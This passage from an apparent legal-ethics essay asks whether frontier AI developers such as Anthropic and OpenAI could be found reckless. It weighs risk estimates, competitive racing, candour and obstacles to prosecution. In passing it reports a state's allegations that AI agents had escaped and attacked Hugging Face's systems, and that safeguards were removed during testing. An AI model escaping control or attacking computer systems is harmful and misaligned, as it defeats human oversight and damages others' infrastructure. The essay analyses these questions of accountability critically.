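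Amodei does not put a number on "very small", but even a 0.1% chance of killing everyone alive has an expected toll of about eight million people. That is less than a fifth of the figure for a single launch in the example of the fifty, but a court that followed *People v. Hall* would surely still call the risk substantial. But a prosecutor could not simply multiply Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" by the world's population, because that phrase could include outcomes far less terrible than extinction.

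### What rivals and safeguards can justify

Amodei relies mainly on competitors copying Anthropic's safeguards. He says explicitly that the Race to the Top does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. The relevant comparison is therefore with the director whose rival will build a system regardless of what she does, and whose own launch helps only if it makes the rival's system much safer.

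Amodei's story about recruits is some evidence that competitors copy Anthropic, but a company might adopt a popular safety practice to attract staff and go on building just as fast. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence also encourages others to pursue it. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". The disagreement is about how competitors behave, and evidence could in principle settle it. That evidence would need to show which safeguards competitors copied, how much those safeguards helped, and how much sooner competitors launched because Anthropic was ahead.

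The argument about authoritarian states also depends on values. Suppose racing ahead carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, while going slowly halves that risk but makes an authoritarian government 20 percentage points more likely to control the most powerful AI. Two people could accept these figures and still disagree about what to do if only one thinks life under such a government would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe.

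Even someone who takes that danger seriously may think developers have a better option. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, with American developers resuming only if that fails, and then as slowly as they can without losing. On this view, developers are giving up on an alternative that no one has properly tried.

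Amodei says that people *can* make the risks very small, not that they already have. The residual risk depends on the precautions in place when a company trains or releases a model. Similarly, a motorist who drives with worn brakes is driving an unsafe car, even if he is right that a garage could make it safe. Amodei also writes that the industry must "slow down enough to navigate it safely". A prosecutor would treat this as an admission that the industry is going too fast. Amodei's lawyers could answer that Anthropic acted on his concern by delaying its next model.

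Six weeks might be ample time to secure a building, but Lifland thinks that making the risk from AI very small would take many years, probably with international cooperation. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If Amodei honestly believes this and is wrong, he has made a mistake of fact and would be at most negligent about the risk he missed.

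California alleges in its suit that OpenAI builds safeguards into its public models but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. There can be a good reason for this, because testers cannot discover what a model can do if filters stop it. But everyone else's safety then depends on the test environment. Like the cement that Merrick had ready for his cable, safeguards added before release do nothing about the danger beforehand. The California Attorney General also says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped. It would be evidence of recklessness if staff saw the signs and carried on, but of negligence if they missed them.

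OpenAI has also defended releasing imperfect systems as a way of learning to make safer ones. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if AI improves in a continuous series of steps, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one. Florida quotes Altman making the same argument in 2025, when he spoke of deploying systems "while the stakes are relatively low". This is a good reason to release a weak system whose failures people can correct, but a much worse reason to release one that might cause a catastrophe, because the people who would need to learn from the failure might not survive it.

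### Weighing and gross deviation

Even if a court accepted every prediction the developers make, it would still have to decide whether the benefits justified the remaining risk. The developers themselves have said that this decision should not be theirs alone. In an older post, *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI wrote that the "bounds and defaults" of AI systems should be a democratic choice for the whole world, but that it did not yet know how to arrange this. Altman and Brockman likewise say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. If so, a developer who goes ahead before society has decided is acting on its own weighing of the benefits and risks.

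Critics also have to compare the risks and benefits of the same systems. Florida argues that the dangers of ChatGPT, including extinction, outweigh its benefits to ordinary users. But if extinction is a risk mainly of much more capable future systems, critics should in fairness compare it with the benefits of those systems, such as new medicines, and not just with help writing emails. Developers would make the opposite mistake if they used cures they expect in 2040 to justify rushing out a chatbot in 2024.

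Imposing a risk on people who did not agree to it can be easier to justify if they will be compensated for any harm, as when a factory can pay its neighbours for whatever damage it does. According to the nonprofits, Anthropic has told investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too great for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. A developer that could never pay for the harm has to justify the risk entirely by its benefits, many of which will go to people other than those it puts at risk.

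In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei accepts that a developer should be liable for the damage it causes if it did not take "reasonable care". That test is objective, so by his own standard, an honest belief that Anthropic had been careful enough would not protect the company if a court found that it hadn't.

Under the Model Penal Code, a prosecutor would also have to prove a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. OpenAI's reply to California would help the defense on this point, since a company is less obviously an outlier if every major laboratory has the same problem. The reply would also hurt the defense, because a company that says everyone has identified a challenge admits that it has identified it too. Common practice is also only a partial answer, as the Hong Kong solicitors found.

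Florida's most specific allegation concerns GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The state says that OpenAI learned of a coming Google launch, moved its own to the day before, and then tested the model for one week instead of the months that proper testing required. It also says that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted longer. If Florida could prove all this, a jury might well find a gross deviation with regard to vulnerable users. That would not show that Altman recklessly risked a catastrophe, because he may have had good reason to think GPT-4o could not cause one.

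The developers' recent restraint counts in their favour, but a jury could also use it as a standard to judge them by. OpenAI paused in September and Anthropic has delayed its next model, so neither can easily claim that competition makes every delay impossible. In *Our principles*, OpenAI says it expects periods in which it must work with others to ensure that serious safety problems are sufficiently solved "before proceeding further with our work". If such a period came and OpenAI proceeded anyway, the statement would be evidence against it, like the director's broken rule about her safety test.

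### Whether candour should count against a developer

Two chemical plants stand beside schools, and each has a 2% chance a year of a deadly leak. One manager has had the tanks inspected and posts the figure on the gate. The other has never had an inspection and sincerely believes that tanks like his do not leak. If both plants leak, the first manager may be guilty of manslaughter by recklessness because he was aware of the risk. The second is not reckless under *R v G*, although he did less to protect people.

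AI developers are in a similar position. The nonprofits can build a case on Amodei's 25% estimate because he stated it publicly. An executive with the same systems and files who had sincerely dismissed the danger would have given them nothing to quote and would lack the awareness that recklessness requires.

Part of this problem concerns proof. An executive who expects a 25% chance of disaster but keeps quiet is as aware of the risk as Amodei, so in principle the law treats them alike. In practice, the quiet executive is harder to convict. Companies that expect a jury to see their documents may keep damaging words out of them, as General Motors did when it banned words such as "defect". California's figure of more than 80 incidents raises the same problem, because a company that never counted its failures would have had no number to admit.

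Courts could refuse to admit a developer's published risk estimate as evidence of guilt. American courts already have a similar rule for repairs. Plaintiffs generally cannot use a repair to prove that the defendant was negligent before making it, partly because allowing this could discourage repairs. But unlike a repair, an estimate may be the best evidence of what a developer knew when she decided to go ahead. If publishing an estimate made it inadmissible, a developer who expected a disaster and didn't care could protect herself by publishing hers.

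A better remedy is to make it harder for executives to remain ignorant of the risks. Amodei's proposed laws would require developers to assess risks, submit to audits and give outside evaluators access like that of employees. An executive who had to read an independent assessment before each launch could not easily claim she had never considered the danger, and she would break the law if she refused to read it. She might still read the assessment and sincerely disbelieve it. Offences based on gross negligence could cover her if her disbelief was unreasonable enough, and civil claims already can.

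The rest of the problem would remain even if courts could read minds, because the law distinguishes between someone who sees a danger and someone who doesn't. Greenberg thinks awareness matters because the first plant manager knew that children might die and had an opportunity to act on that knowledge, so it is fair to ask him why he didn't close the plant. It would be unfair to convict the second manager of a choice he never made, but the law can still blame him for failing to inspect his tanks.

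A moral critic can rank the two managers on more than their awareness of the risk. The first manager deserves credit for the notice on the gate, which allowed parents to move their children to another school and allowed the council to close the plant, but warning people does not show that he was right to keep the plant open. Nor does receiving a warning amount to consent when people have nowhere else to go, as is true of everyone a frontier AI system might kill. If the second manager believed his tanks were safe because he had never checked, his sincerity deserves little credit, and he may well be the worse of the two, even though only the first is reckless.

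### Obstacles to a prosecution

Crimes such as manslaughter require a death, and no AI catastrophe has happened. A prosecutor in a state that follows the Model Penal Code could instead charge reckless endangerment, which covers conduct that may put another person in danger of death or serious injury. England has no general offence of this kind. Endangerment is the only charge that could be of use where the risk is human extinction, because nobody would be left to prosecute afterwards. But the prosecutor would have to prove the danger beyond reasonable doubt, and the defence could call respected experts who think there is almost none.

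After a smaller disaster, the main difficulty would be proving causation. If a terrorist made a pathogen with advice from a chatbot, a textbook and a former colleague, prosecutors would have to show that the chatbot made the difference. A court might also decide that the terrorist's deliberate crime, not the developer's carelessness, was the legal cause of the deaths. The attack on Hugging Face is easier to trace because the agents were running on OpenAI's own models. But its victims were computer systems, and the main federal hacking statute generally requires intent or knowledge. California calls the attack foreseeable, but that falls far short of saying that OpenAI intended it.

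Governments also allow companies to build frontier AI, and often encourage them. Altman and Brockman write that countries have "a growing stake" in developing the most capable systems. Permission is not a complete defence, since a licensed driver can still drive recklessly. Amodei agrees that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. But jurors asked to imagine a law-abiding person in a developer's situation would notice that no law had forbidden the launch.

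Being candid with officials could help a developer's defence. If officials had heard Amodei's 25% estimate and still let him continue, they would share some of the responsibility, and their decision would be some evidence that his own was not a gross deviation. Only a developer that told officials what it knew could make this argument. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to give the state detailed information about all of its incidents, and the state cannot have decided to tolerate incidents it didn't know about.
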